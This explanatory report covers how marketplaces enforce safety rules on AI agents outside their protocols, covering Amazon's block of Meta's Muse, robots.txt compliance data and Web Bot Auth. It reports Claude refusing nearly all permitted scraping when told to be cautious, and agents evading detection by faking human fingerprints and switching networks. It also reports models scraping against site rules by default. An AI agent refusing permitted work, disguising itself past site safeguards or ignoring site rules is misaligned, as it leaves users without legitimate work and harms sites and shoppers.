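# Enforcing safety rules on AI agents that do not follow a marketplace's shared protocol

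## What it means for an agent to decline a marketplace's protocol

AI agents are programs built on AI models that plan and take actions for someone, such as browsing, buying or sending messages. Online shops and platforms have begun to offer these programs a protocol, an agreed way to identify themselves, place orders and pay. The protocol is optional, and an agent with an ordinary web browser can reach many of the same shops through the pages meant for people. The shop then has to apply its safety rules to software whose maker never agreed to them. Its tools include identity checks, entry conditions, certificates, traffic controls, penalties and lawsuits, each of which works on some agents but not others.

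### Amazon's block of Muse

Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, from its store on the night of 20 September 2026, twelve days after Meta launched it. Bishop (2026) first reported the block in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*. People give Muse errands in a chat window, and it carries them out with a real browser on a virtual machine, a computer that exists as software in a data centre. Shoppers who then sent it to amazon.com saw a notice that an "unauthorized AI agent" was breaking the Conditions of Use they had accepted. Meta had already declined a request to remove Amazon from Muse, according to The Business Times' *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI agent from its retail site* (2026).

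Search Engine Journal examined each of Amazon's three reasons for blocking Meta's Muse agent. First, Meta never told Amazon that Muse would visit the store. Second, Muse does not identify itself when it browses, although Amazon's terms require agents to do so with a snippet of text in their web requests (Deutscher, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse agent from shopping on users' behalf*). Third, Muse "appears to capture and store customer credentials", which Amazon considers a privacy and security risk.

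Meta's account of its design is mainly relevant to the third reason. When a user hands over a password, a background service called authd stores it inside that user's virtual machine. The model that drives the browser is given only a surrogate token in place of the password. As a login request leaves the machine, a separate component called Sentinel swaps the token for the real password, which reaches the shop without passing through the model. Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026) repeats the assurance and adds that every purchase needs the user's approval. Meta's launch announcement (2026) also described a one-time payment card that hides the shopper's real card details.

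Amazon complains that Muse stores passwords. Meta agrees that it does but argues that the storage is safe, so the two companies contradict each other less than the headlines suggest. Outsiders can hardly judge whether the storage is safe. In the coverage up to 22 September, Search Engine Journal found no independent check of Meta's description and no published evidence for Amazon's claim, which Amazon qualified with "appears to". Deutscher adds that Meta could in theory still reach the data in a user's machine, and that it was building a version to make such access impossible.

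There is no factual dispute about identification. Meta wrote that Muse's browsing "will appear as your activity", though *Meta Published 2 Documents About Muse And Only One Mentions Attacks* (Manic, 2026) points out that this appeared only in an engineering post. *How to Detect Meta’s Muse AI Agent Traffic*, a page from Fingerprint, which sells bot detection, also reports that Muse alters its browser fingerprint (the technical traits by which a site recognises a browser) and suppresses the flags that usually reveal automation. Amazon could still tell Muse from human shoppers, but it has not explained how.

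Amazon's choice of a rule from its Conditions of Use is odd, because these are a contract with the shopper and all three complaints concern Meta, which is not a party to it. Amazon had few alternatives, since in August an appeals court had thrown out the order it won under anti-hacking law against Perplexity, which makes another shopping agent.

Retailers have since treated Muse differently. *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade* (Herrera, 2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up Muse by October. That month Meta tried to ease businesses' concerns about how the agent reaches their sites, according to *Meta discusses protocols for agentic commerce* (Hutchinson, 2026). In November Muse lost access to eBay, at least intermittently, and eBay would not say why (The Paypers, *eBay limits third-party AI agent access*). Walmart, by contrast,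 opened its own gateway to Muse on 24 November (Search Engine Journal, *Your AI Shopping Assistant Chooses From What The Store Hands It*). By then Amazon and Meta were negotiating, mostly over search results and advertising, but Herrera's sources could not say whether they would reach a deal. Amazon's block was still in place on 30 November, when Reuters published the shopping test in *Can an AI shopping assistant make Santa's job easier?* (2026). Meta declined to comment to Reuters on Amazon's specific assertions.

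### The parties and the rules

Muse is the *agent* in this story. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, defines an agent as a program that repeatedly plans a step, acts and observes the outcome.

An agent's *principal* is the person or organisation it acts for, here the shopper. Meta builds and hosts Muse and decided how it would look to websites, but it is not the principal. This split causes much of the difficulty in applying rules to agents, because the shop has a contract with the shopper, who did not design the behaviour the shop objects to.

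An *open marketplace* is a setting where agents belonging to many owners deal with one another and no single body governs them all. Amazon's store alone hardly qualifies, because it has an owner. Online shopping as a whole does qualify, and Amazon has authority only over its own pages.

An *interaction protocol* is an agreed format and set of steps that agents use to identify themselves, exchange messages, pay, or settle disputes. In Walmart's gateway, for example, Muse passes on a shopping list, Walmart sends back matching products, and the shopper pays with the card saved in the Walmart account. A *safety norm* is a rule of conduct meant to prevent harm, such as not deceiving buyers or passing on malicious instructions.

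A *non-participating agent* does not follow the marketplace's protocol, for whatever reason. An *undeclared agent* does not identify itself as an agent to the service it uses. Muse is both on Amazon. A bot that signed its requests with Web Bot Auth, a draft standard for proving who sent them, and then used the ordinary checkout would be declared but non-participating. The developers of a non-participating agent either built it to work without the protocol or never built the part that would use it, so the agent itself does not "decline" the protocol in the way a person would.

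### What an enforcer loses at each tier

Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers, according to the minimum governance that any two interacting agents have in common.

Under *singular governance*, one organisation governs every agent. It sets their objectives and permissions and controls the systems they run on. If an agent breaks a rule, the organisation changes the agent.

Under *federated governance*, several organisations bring their agents into a shared environment with agreed rules. The enforcer cannot open up and alter another organisation's agent, and other members may have reasons not to follow the rules fully. But the agreement still allows the enforcer to demand records or suspend a member.

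In *open environments*, agents meet unknown counterparties with no agreement between them and no central authority to vouch for either side. Reid and colleagues treat distrust as the default, with every interaction contained and verified. Shared standards can raise the minimum level of safety, but only among those who choose to adopt them.

Suppose no agent may place an order above $500 unless a person has confirmed it. A company that runs all the agents can write the limit into their permissions. A federated platform can put the rule in its membership terms, ask for a confirmation record with each large order, and suspend members who forge one. A shop in an open environment can do neither, but it can hold every order above $500 until someone answers a text message, which also inconveniences its human customers.

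An agent's tier depends on the arrangement between its provider and the site it is visiting. Muse operates under something close to federated governance at Walmart, because Walmart has published terms for agents and Meta has connected to its gateway. On a site without such an arrangement, the same agent is in an open environment. Reid and colleagues make a related point about organisations, which enter a tier by deciding where to deploy rather than by reaching a level of technical skill.

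### Why agents stay outside the protocol

Some owners do not know that a protocol exists. Reid and colleagues describe consumer agents such as OpenClaw and Hermes, which pursue open-ended requests with considerable freedom. A company would have its risk and compliance staff review such a tool first, but a consumer switches it on, and nobody has the job of reading a shop's policy on agents.

Other agents are technically unable to comply. The Paypers' *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI agent over shopping access* reports that Muse connects through a service's public interface where there is one and uses the browser where there isn't. Search Engine Journal's *What Personal AI Agents Like Meta Muse And OpenAI Dots Mean* describes the same split, with agreed connectors for partners and a cloud browser for everyone else. A shop that offers agents no interface has little reason to blame them for not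 using one. The department store chain Kohl's, for example, told Reuters that it does not support purchases by outside agents.

Other companies decline because of what joining may require, such as engineering work, fees, or giving up control over which products the user sees. Amazon's chief executive has said that outside agents would have to provide a "fair exchange of value". A company that finds the terms too demanding may prefer to have its agent keep using the marketplace through a browser.

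Other agents have makers who want to avoid being blocked. Search Engine Journal counted 99 named agents in Amazon's robots.txt, the file in which a website posts its rules for automated visitors. All 99 were barred from the entire site, so an agent that truthfully gave one of those names would be refused. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) recounts Amazon's allegation that Perplexity disguised its Comet browser as a human user to get past technical barriers.

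The last group is hostile, meaning the principal wants the harm. In October, The Verge found that Muse could tie up listings on The RealReal, a secondhand designer site, by repeatedly adding items to a user's cart. A reseller who wanted to keep rival buyers away from a handbag could have Muse do this.

The groups call for different remedies. A notice helps with agents that do not know about the protocol, a working interface with those that cannot use it, and a less burdensome protocol with those that are reluctant to follow it. Agents that hide may declare themselves if their makers can trust that shops will admit declared agents. Only hostile agents call for enforcement from the start. But a shop sees an agent's traffic, not its motives, and Fingerprint concedes that legitimate traffic hides in much the same way as suspicious traffic. Its software labels Muse "bad" because the agent does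 not declare itself, though Fingerprint notes that the label does not by itself indicate malice.

A shop that treats every undeclared agent as hostile will therefore produce *false exclusions*, where it blocks or penalises a human or agent that broke no rule. This may happen even between partners. In the Reuters test, Muse failed three times to buy a skincare set from Ulta, a partner of Meta's, and Ulta said its automated security had stopped some of the requests. Meta denied that Ulta was blocking Muse.

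### Participation does not settle safety

One eBay user had Muse compile a daily digest of watches for sale, with links, prices, shipping details and notes on condition. This went on for several weeks, until eBay's site stopped responding to the agent. No use of an agreed interface has been reported. It is hard to identify anyone this harmed, since Muse read public listings and told one person about them.

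Harm that a protocol would allow is just as easy to find. Search Engine Journal had nine AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google shop from the same six shelves, some of which held an obvious fake with a perfect rating from tens of thousands of reviews and a price no more than a quarter of the normal one. The models bought the fake 65% of the time when it came first in the list, and 34% of the time when it was in any other position. Muse was not among the models, and the test had no human shoppers for comparison. But an agent could identify itself and pay correctly, make the same purchase, and leave its principal with a worthless product. A protocol for identity and payment has no step that would block this purchase.

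To measure safety, a marketplace has to examine the norms themselves and whether it can tell when an agent breaks one, rather than count how many agents have joined its protocol.

### Which norms an outsider can check

Some of an agent's conduct is recorded on systems it does not control. Spending is the easiest to check. Reuters gave Muse $200 to buy presents for five fictional relatives and could confirm that it stayed within budget. Request rates are nearly as easy, since any server can count the requests it receives. Help Net Security's *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (2026) cites a sample of Muse traffic in which the security company DataDome found that 8.9% of requests went to sensitive pages such as logins, payments and forms. The RealReal could find repeated cart-filling in its own records, and it updated its bot controls after The Verge's report.

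Whoever receives a message can also see its content, but may have the full text of an exchange and still miss its purpose. Reid and colleagues list hidden coordination between agents, and communication that drifts beyond what humans can read, among the failures that concern them.

Other norms concern what happens inside the agent or the company behind it: its instructions, its training, and what it does with the data it obtains. A shop cannot verify compliance with these norms by observing the agent from outside. The dispute over Muse's credential store is an example. Search Engine Journal says it could be settled by an independent audit of the virtual machine, with Meta's consent, or by the evidence behind Amazon's claim.

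A marketplace can accidentally write a rule that depends on something it cannot see. eBay's user agreement, for example, prohibits agents that place orders without human review. Enforcing this requires knowing whether a person reviewed the order first, which eBay cannot see. The problem is easy to miss because the rule is worded as one about orders, which eBay can see. Reuters knew that Muse asked for approval before each purchase because Muse was buying on its behalf, but the shops received only the order and could not tell whether anyone had approved it.

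A marketplace can solve this by basing its rule on a fact it can observe instead of one it can't. In October, Walmart began requiring shoppers to sign in to its website before completing a purchase through Muse. A sign-in proves less than a considered approval would, but Walmart can verify it without relying on Meta, and that matters more when a rule has to work on agents it doesn't know.

### Making a violation impossible, or penalising it

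Once a marketplace can recognise a violation, it can either make the violation impossible by design, which is usually called *regimentation*, or leave it possible and penalise whoever commits it. The distinction comes from two fields of computer science. Research on normative multi-agent systems studies groups of programs under rules they can break. Research on electronic institutions designs software environments that every participant must act through and that accept only permitted moves.

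Walmart's gateway regiments one norm by never giving agents the shopper's card details, so they cannot leak them. eBay bans unreviewed orders, but such an order can still go through, and eBay then has to discover the breach and respond.

Prevention needs a *gatekeeper*, a party that can refuse an agent something it needs, such as entry, a listing or payment. It also needs a test precise enough for software to apply, such as "spend no more than $200" rather than "do not deceive buyers." An electronic institution has a built-in gatekeeper because participants can act only through the institution, but agents in an open marketplace have other ways to act. After Muse lost access to eBay, The Verge found that it sometimes sent users to outside sites that mirrored eBay's listings, where eBay's rules don't apply.

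Penalties handle vague norms better, because a person can judge the case afterwards. They work only if the violation is detected and someone with something to lose can be held responsible. Reid and colleagues observe that agents have transient identities and that deterrents such as dismissal or liability do not apply to them. A penalty therefore has to fall on the agent's principal or the company that supplies the agent.

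Amazon's block combines the two approaches. It prevents access, but only by agents that Amazon has detected, and the accompanying notice threatens the shopper's standing under a contract. Reid and colleagues also describe *recovery controls*, which catch a failure already under way and limit the damage. Cancelling an order, for example, neither stops the violation nor punishes anyone, but this kind of control may be the most useful of the three for a buyer who has just lost money.

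### Who can act

Web infrastructure companies and payment registries can also act as gatekeepers, alongside shops. Business Standard reports that Cloudflare, which provides infrastructure and security for a large part of the web, has since 15 September blocked agents by default on pages with advertisements, for domains new to its service. The same article describes a planned registry in India to verify and monitor agents that pay over UPI, the national payment system. The table compares these powers with those of the other parties.

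| Who | What they can do about a non-participating agent | Where their reach ends |
|---|---|---|
| Marketplace | Refuse entry, require a sign-in, cap requests | At its own site, and at agents it fails to recognise |
| Payment network | Decline or cap payments, register the agents that pay | At conduct that involves no payment |
| Infrastructure company | Block agents across many sites at once | At agents that pass for people, and at sites that change the default |
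| Model provider | Change how the agent behaves, give it a name, keep it off a site | At agents built on other companies' models |
| Court | Order a company to stop, award damages | At defendants nobody can identify, and at conduct the law does not cover |
| Counterparty | Verify claims, share less, walk away | At its own dealings |

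## Estimating how far voluntary compliance will go

Blocking, payment caps and lawsuits cost money, and some of them affect customers who did nothing wrong, so a marketplace should estimate how much voluntary compliance can achieve before using them. Counting the agents likely to follow its protocol is not enough, because a few agents outside the protocol may cause most of the harm.

### Who joins and who stays out

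The choice to join belongs to the *operator*, the company or person that runs an agent and decides how it behaves. Meta, for example, is the operator of Muse. An operator that joins gets a benefit *b*, such as faster checkout, and pays a cost *c*, such as engineering work and fees. It also gives up *g*, whatever it was gaining from conduct that the safety norm forbids. It joins when

*b* − *c* ≥ *g*

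In a hypothetical marketplace with 100 operators, *b* is $10 a month and *c* is $4, so operators with a *g* of up to $6 join. Fifty operators gain $1 a month from the forbidden conduct, forty gain $5, five gain $10 and five gain $140. If every dollar gained costs someone else a dollar, the harm totals $1,000 a month. The ninety operators in the first two groups join and stop the forbidden conduct, which removes $250 of the harm. The marketplace then has 90% coverage, but 75% of the harm remains.

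Joining costs most for the operators who profit most from breaking the norm, so they are the ones who stay out. Certification can suffer from the same selection effect. The marketplace can respond by raising *b*, lowering *c*, or making it more expensive to stay out. If staying out costs an operator *s* a month, it joins when *b* − *c* + *s* ≥ *g*.

| Change (all numbers invented) | *b* − *c* + *s* | Operators who join | Harm left per month |
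|---|---|---|---|
| None | $6 | 90 | $750 |
| Raise *b* from $10 to $14 | $10 | 95 | $700 |
| Lower *c* from $4 to zero | $10 | 95 | $700 |
| Make staying out cost $4 | $10 | 95 | $700 |
| Make staying out cost $134 | $140 | 100 | $0 |

The three $4 changes have the same calculated effect, but only two of them can be made much larger. The cost of joining can't usefully fall below zero. The benefit can keep rising, but every member receives it, including the ninety who had already joined. If the marketplace paid for the benefit itself, it would spend an extra $13,500 a month to bring in the last ten operators and prevent $750 of harm. A cost on outsiders falls only on operators who stay out, so nobody bears it once everyone has joined. But to impose it, the marketplace has to tell outsiders' agents from human customers, and each customer it mistakes for an agent is a false exclusion.

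All of this assumes that operators who join keep their promise. If nobody checks, an operator can join, collect the benefit and carry on as before. All 100 would then join, because $10 is more than $4, and the harm would stay at $1,000.

### robots.txt as a test

Websites have relied on voluntary compliance for thirty years. A site posts its rules for automated visitors in robots.txt, a text file at a fixed address. Each group of rules starts with a user agent string, the name that a program sends with its requests, and then lists the parts of the site that the program should not visit. A compliant crawler (a program that collects pages in bulk) downloads the file and follows the rules under its own name, or the general rules if it isn't listed.

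If a program ignores a site's robots.txt file, the server still delivers the forbidden pages unless the site has separate blocking software. Any program can also send a false name. Srinivasan (2026), in *AI Agents are Rewriting the Web's Rules of Engagement*, calls the arrangement purely voluntary and quotes guidance, cited in the standard, that the file is not a binding contract. Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fetch, Read, Reuse* that the standard covers crawlers but does not address pages fetched at a user's request.

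Amazon could not name Muse in its robots.txt file. Meta's documentation lists five crawlers, according to Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (2026), and Muse isn't one of them. Amazon already barred three of the five. It could have barred all unnamed visitors, but that would have covered harmless programs too, such as the one that makes previews of Amazon links in Meta's apps. Even then, the rule would have worked only if Meta had built Muse to read the file and obey it.

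The participation model predicts fairly clearly that operators will comply where a forbidden page matters little to them and ignore the text file where the page matters a lot. Reading the file takes an operator almost no effort, and obeying it brings little benefit because the server treats obedient and disobedient programs alike. The decision therefore depends mainly on *g*, the value of the forbidden page.

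OpenAI's policies fit this. PPC Land's *15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed URLs, TollBit finds* (2026) reports that the company honours robots.txt for OAI-SearchBot, which gathers pages for ChatGPT's search features, but says the rules "may not apply" to ChatGPT-User, which opens pages to answer a user's question. A missing page hardly matters to a search index but can ruin the answer if the user asked about that page. Perplexity takes the same view of its user-triggered fetcher, and Google documents that such fetchers generally ignore the file. Anthropic is the exception, with a stated policy that all three of its bots respect robots.txt. The pages it fetches are presumably worth as much to Anthropic as OpenAI's are to OpenAI, so some other benefit, perhaps reputation, must explain the difference.

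Compliance also depends on how strict the rule is. Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues, *Scrapers Selectively Respect robots.txt Directives*, which found that scrapers complied less as the rules became stricter, and that AI search crawlers rarely checked robots.txt. A stricter rule raises *g* because it forbids more. Sites' rules have also become stricter. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for a replacement protocol, reports that between April 2023 and April 2024, restrictions on AI crawlers went from covering almost none of the text from the most actively maintained sites in the collections examined to covering more than a quarter of it.

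### What the measurements show

For agents that fetch pages at a user's request, the best evidence comes from Chen and colleagues. Between September and November 2026, they asked AI services questions about pages on two of their own websites. Each URL carried a unique tag, so the researchers could trace a request to its service regardless of how the software identified itself. Anthropic's fetcher had requested robots.txt within the previous hour for 99.9% of its page requests, while OpenAI's never requested it. xAI's fetcher presented itself as an ordinary browser and used 7,774 network addresses. The researchers could not link any robots.txt request to it, but they would have had no way to recognise one. They also tested ten consumer apps and could confirm that only one read robots.txt before fetching a page.

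The two test sites allowed every crawler on every page, so the tests could not show whether any service would obey a ban. This hardly matters for OpenAI, whose fetcher never reads the rules and could comply only by accident. Anthropic's fetcher does read the rules, but the tests don't establish that it obeys them.

Figures on how often AI bots disobey robots.txt come mainly from TollBit, which sells bot monitoring and content licensing and so benefits when publishers worry about bots. According to TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025), 13.26% of AI bot requests bypassed robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025. Digiday reported that TollBit's figure was 30% by the fourth quarter. Subtracting these figures from 100% does not give a compliance rate, because a request for a page that no rule covers is neither compliant nor noncompliant.

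TollBit's figure for Europe in the first half of 2026 is lower. About 15% of identified AI page fetchers reached forbidden addresses, according to PPC Land, which took the number from another outlet's account of TollBit's report. The earlier figures cover all AI bots, while this one covers one type of bot in one region, so the lower figure is not evidence that behaviour improved after 2025. It also leaves out any fetcher that TollBit could not identify. ChatGPT-User reached forbidden pages on nearly half of the European sites whose rules named it. Newer agents look better partly because fewer sites have written rules for them. Only 9% of European sites bar Anthropic's Claude-User, compared with 26% in North America.

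In *ScrapeBench*, Imperial, Slate and Kolt (2026) tested the AI models inside agents rather than the companies' fetching software. They told six models to scrape the front pages of 1,626 popular websites that forbid scraping. Given only that instruction, five almost never complied with the ban, and Grok 4.2 complied on 11% of the sites. Because 1,024 of the sites ban scraping only in their terms of service, these figures don't measure compliance with robots.txt.

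Compliance depended heavily on the prompt. With an added instruction to follow the site's rules, Claude Opus 4.6 complied 40.1% of the time. With the rules pasted into the prompt instead, Claude, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all complied more than 70% of the time. Links to the rules were much less effective. GPT-5.2 opened robots.txt every time it had a link, but complied on only 14.2% of the sites. When models explained their violations, about 70% of the explanations relied on a permissive robots.txt and disregarded the terms of service.

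The participation model does not account for this well. It assumes that an operator weighed the gain from breaking a rule, but in these tests nobody had made that decision, and the models scraped by default. That is good news for a marketplace, because changing a default costs little and doesn't require anyone to give up much revenue. Imperial and colleagues suggest that it may be appropriate to require model providers to add such instructions themselves.

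An agent that is cautious by default also refuses permitted work. When told to ignore the site's rules, Claude refused to scrape 99.7% of the sites that ban scraping, but also 98.5% of those that don't. People didn't distinguish much between the two kinds of site either. Human participants given the plain instruction declined to scrape 48.9% of the forbidden sites and 38.9% of the permitted ones. Measuring only compliance would miss the unnecessary refusals in both cases.

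### What agent developers disclose

A marketplace can also look at what operators already do voluntarily. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) examined 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. For 21 of them, it found no documentation that the agent discloses by default that it is an AI. Only seven published stable user agent strings and network addresses that a site could use to recognise them. Six explicitly used Chrome-like names and home or local network addresses, which made their traffic look human. One, ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests cryptographically.

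The developers of six agents stated that their crawlers respect robots.txt, while 16 agents had no clear statement about robots.txt, CAPTCHAs or how they access websites. One developer, Browser Use, advertised its agent's ability to get past anti-bot systems and browse "like a human". Staufer and colleagues worked from public documents and did not test behaviour, so some agents may identify themselves without a published policy, and others may not follow the good policies they have. They invited every company to correct its entry, but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. The index also predates Muse.

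The same 30 agents show that developers will adopt a voluntary standard when it helps them. Twenty supported the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect agents to tools and data, which Anthropic had published only in November 2024. A developer that supports it gets access to many tools and gives up no profitable conduct, so *b* is high and *g* is close to zero. Identification, by contrast, mostly benefits the site, and where the site uses an agent's name to refuse it, *b* is negative.

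In August 2025, Cloudflare documented Perplexity using undeclared names and changing networks to fetch pages from sites that had barred its declared crawler, as *terms.txt* recounts. An agent can also go undeclared without taking such steps. Many browsing agents run on the same software as Chrome and send the same generic name as a human's browser, according to *FP-Agent* (2026), a study of how to recognise them. *FP-Agent* concludes that voluntary identification is ineffective for agents that don't identify themselves.

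### The case for voluntary standards

Voluntary standards can still be useful, partly because they can work quickly. Until 15 October 2026, Chen and colleagues saw Anthropic's fetcher reuse stored copies of pages marked "no-store", a label meaning that software should not keep a copy. From 17 October, it fetched those pages afresh for every question. Anthropic needed no new protocol or law to make this change. However, its fetcher still reused pages with related labels, and in a check on a public site it sometimes answered from a very old copy of a page marked "no-store".

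Voluntary standards are also cheap and leave room to experiment. Srinivasan describes several recent protocols that prove different things about an agent. Web Bot Auth shows which company operates a bot. A login based on a cryptocurrency wallet gives an agent a lasting identity that can build a reputation. A payment protocol called x402 can show which user authorised a purchase. A government that made one of these compulsory at the outset would have had to guess which kind of proof marketplaces would need. Srinivasan also worries that a handful of identity providers could become a cartel that shuts out small developers. Compulsory rules drafted around those providers would make that more likely.

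Adoption becomes much easier once a benefit depends on the standard. A server that uses x402 responds to a request by demanding payment, and the agent gets the resource only after it pays. The protocol had handled more than 75 million transactions by December 2025. By contrast, a site that publishes robots.txt usually gives the agent the page even if the agent ignores the file.

### Why encryption spread

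The most encouraging precedent is website encryption, which spread even though no law required most sites to adopt it. An encrypted site needs a certificate, which owners once had to buy and usually install by hand. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that opened to the public in December 2015, issued certificates free and had software obtain and renew them automatically. It reports that the share of encrypted page loads rose from 58% in mid-2017 to 81% in early 2020.

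The certificates were free, and browser makers also penalized sites that went without one. In July 2018 Chrome began to label every unencrypted page "Not secure", and browsers reserved some new features for encrypted sites. Adopting encryption was legally voluntary, but a few gatekeepers raised *s* for every site that held out. Large email providers later put similar pressure on bulk senders who did not authenticate their mail.

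Agent protocols most resemble Let's Encrypt in how easy they are to adopt, since an operator can automate the signing of requests just as site owners automated certificates. But they lack the other conditions that helped encryption spread. Browsers can always detect an unencrypted connection, while a shop often can't tell whether a visitor is an undeclared agent, so it can't reliably penalize operators who stay out. Amazon and others may also refuse an agent that declares itself, and sites faced no similar loss of visitors when they adopted encryption.

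The largest difference is in *g*. Encryption cost ordinary sites almost no revenue and dishonest sites little. Phishing sites, which imitate real businesses to steal passwords, also got certificates, because a basic certificate shows only that the applicant controls the web address. Let's Encrypt reached near-universal adoption with a standard that did not restrict a site's conduct. A marketplace that wants to stop agents from deceiving buyers is asking some operators to give up their income, so it should expect lower coverage.

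### Which gaps are coordination problems

Reid and colleagues call coverage in open environments "incomplete by construction". They see the remaining work as collective-action problems, in which everyone would gain from a shared system but no single organisation can build it. They count taking part in consortia, standards bodies and public consultations among the few ways an organisation that deploys agents can influence what happens outside its own systems.

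This problem can arise in the invented marketplace. A protocol is worth more when more operators use it, so suppose *b* is 12 cents for each member instead of a fixed $10. The first operator to join would pay $4 for a benefit of 12 cents, so nobody joins. Yet if all fifty operators with a *g* of $1 joined together, each would receive $6, pay $4 and give up $1, for a net gain of $1. Membership would then stall at fifty, because the operators with a *g* of $5 gain from joining only once there are 75 members. If all ninety joined at once, they would all have reason to stay.

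A large operator or a group of shops could solve this by committing first, or by paying early members until the protocol is worth joining without payment. But the last ten operators, who account for $750 of the $1,000 in harm, would still stay out. For them, *b* − *c* is less than *g* even if the other ninety join, and better coordination among those ninety won't change that unless they also agree to put outsiders at a disadvantage.

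## Identifying agents and the people behind them

To penalize operators who stay outside its protocol, a marketplace has to know which visitors are agents and who is responsible for them. A digital signature can show which operator runs an agent that identifies itself as one. Detection software can estimate whether other visitors are agents. Neither method identifies an agent's principal, the person or organization it acts for. A marketplace may need to know who the principal is to seek compensation or enforce a lasting ban.

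### How Web Bot Auth works

Websites have mostly recognised bots by name, which is easy to fake, and by network address. Addresses are harder to fake, but operators rent them from cloud companies, share them and change them. Web Bot Auth adds a signature that only the holder of a secret key can produce. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is developing it. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the group's September 2026 draft.

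Suppose a company runs a shopping agent from the domain agent.example, and the agent needs a page from shop.example.

1. The company generates a pair of keys. It signs with the private key, which it keeps secret. Anyone who has the public key can check a signature but cannot produce one.
2. The company publishes the public key in a directory, a small file at a fixed address on agent.example.
3. When the agent requests a page, its software signs a short text with the private key. The text includes the shop's domain or the page's full address, and says where to find the public key. It also gives the time of signing, an expiry time, and a code for the key. Meunier and Major recommend an expiry of no more than 24 hours.
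4. The agent sends its request with three extra lines: the signature, a list of what the signature covers, and the location of the directory.
5. The shop fetches the directory, unless it already has a recent copy, and finds the right key. It then checks that the signature matches the request and has not expired.

The request is "verified" if the check succeeds, "invalid" if it fails, and "unverified" if the shop can't get the key, perhaps because the directory is offline. Meunier and Major advise shops to keep unverified requests separate from the other two. If a shop treated them as forgeries, an outage at agent.example would make all the company's agents look fake.

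The shop recognises the visitor by the directory's address rather than by the key, so it still recognises the company when the company regularly replaces its keys. The shop can limit, admit or block requests under that address, as it already does with network addresses.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone holding a key published at agent.example signed the listed parts of the request. If the shop knows which company controls agent.example, it also knows which operator's key was used. The signature does not show whether the operator is honest, whether the shopper agreed to the purchase, or which AI model chose the product. The draft excludes the user's identity and consent from its scope and has no field for the model. If Meta signed Muse's requests, Amazon could reliably recognise Muse but would learn nothing from the signatures about how Muse stores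 passwords.

The signature may also cover less of the request than a shop expects. In its minimal form, it covers the shop's domain and the directory's location, so until it expires it is valid for any page or action on that site, and someone who intercepted it could reuse it. An operator can narrow its scope by also signing the page address. But the body of the request, which typically carries the contents of an order, is unprotected unless the operator also signs a digest, a short code calculated from the body. A shop that wants to use signatures as evidence of what an agent ordered should ask operators to sign the digest.

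Stolen keys are another weakness, because the draft defines no way to withdraw a key before it expires (*revocation*). The operator can delete the key from its directory, but each site keeps accepting it until the site's stored copy expires. Meunier and Major's sample directory lets sites keep a copy for a day, so a key deleted at noon on Monday could still work at some sites until nearly noon on Tuesday.

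An operator can abandon one address and set up another. Meunier and Major acknowledge this and say that the protocol is for honest clients that want sites to recognise them. Signatures therefore suit a list of agents that a shop admits much better than a list of agents it bans. A banned operator can get off the ban list by changing its address, but the new address won't be on the list of admitted agents.

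A missing signature is not evidence of anything, since ordinary browsers do not sign their requests either. Blocking all unsigned traffic, which specification.website's *Web Bot Auth* lists as a common mistake, would turn away most of a shop's human customers.

### Who signs and who checks

Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, a service for companies that build agents, signs requests by default, according to Lumar's *Web Bot Auth directory*. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* lists ChatGPT agent, Goose, Browserbase and Anchor Browser in its first group of signed agents. Google signs only some of its agent's requests, according to its *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)*, which advises sites to keep checking network addresses and names as well.

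The *FP-Agent* study lists Atlas, Browser Use, Comet and Skyvern as agents that did not use the standard in May 2026. OpenAI makes both Atlas and ChatGPT agent, so a shop can't assume that a company that signs for one product signs for all its products.

Most shops that check signatures will do so through an infrastructure company. Cloudflare, Vercel and Akamai all verify them. Amazon's cloud business added verification to its web firewall in November 2025, and the firewall now lets verified agents through automatically (AWS, 2025). CHEQ, a security company, reports that Shopify gives authenticated agents higher request limits. Signing therefore brings agents benefits of a kind that robots.txt never offered. But a signature doesn't show that an agent behaves well, so a shop whose firewall admits verified agents automatically still needs its own rules for them.

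Companies have deployed Web Bot Auth faster than the IETF has standardised it. The working group planned to submit its technical specifications for approval in April 2026 and its operating guidance in August, but the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* still lists no documents for either date. IETF slides record that the group had no clear view of its scope after its first meeting, which may explain part of the delay. The group adopted the current draft in September 2026, and its details can still change.

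Even when finished, the standard will leave gaps, because the group's charter excludes interfaces between agents, reputation, and ways to tell non-participating bots from people. Akamai contrasts Web Bot Auth, which shows where a request comes from, with "Know Your Agent" schemes, which try to establish who is behind the request and what its purpose is. The payment networks' own schemes share that aim.

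### Recognising agents that do not sign

A site can examine an unsigned visitor's network address, software and behaviour. The address shows whether a request came from a data centre or a home connection, which helps identify some agents that run in the cloud. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) found that ChatGPT Agent always reached the study's test sites through Cloudflare's infrastructure. But an agent on the user's own computer shares the user's address, so a shop that blocks the address also blocks the user.

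Evidence from software fingerprints is mixed. *FP-Agent* recorded seven agents and 56 students as they booked flights, shopped and posted in a forum, then trained a classifier to tell the agents from the students and from one another. Using browser fingerprints alone, the classifier scored 0.82 on a scale where 1 means no errors. It fell short partly because Atlas, Browser Use and Claude for Chrome had identical fingerprints on the same Mac.

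Fayolle and colleagues did better by combining browser fingerprints with network data and request headers, and could tell all six of their agents from humans. But their human visits came from two of the researchers' own laptops. Shoppers use a far greater variety of devices, so the study can't show how many shoppers would be mistaken for agents.

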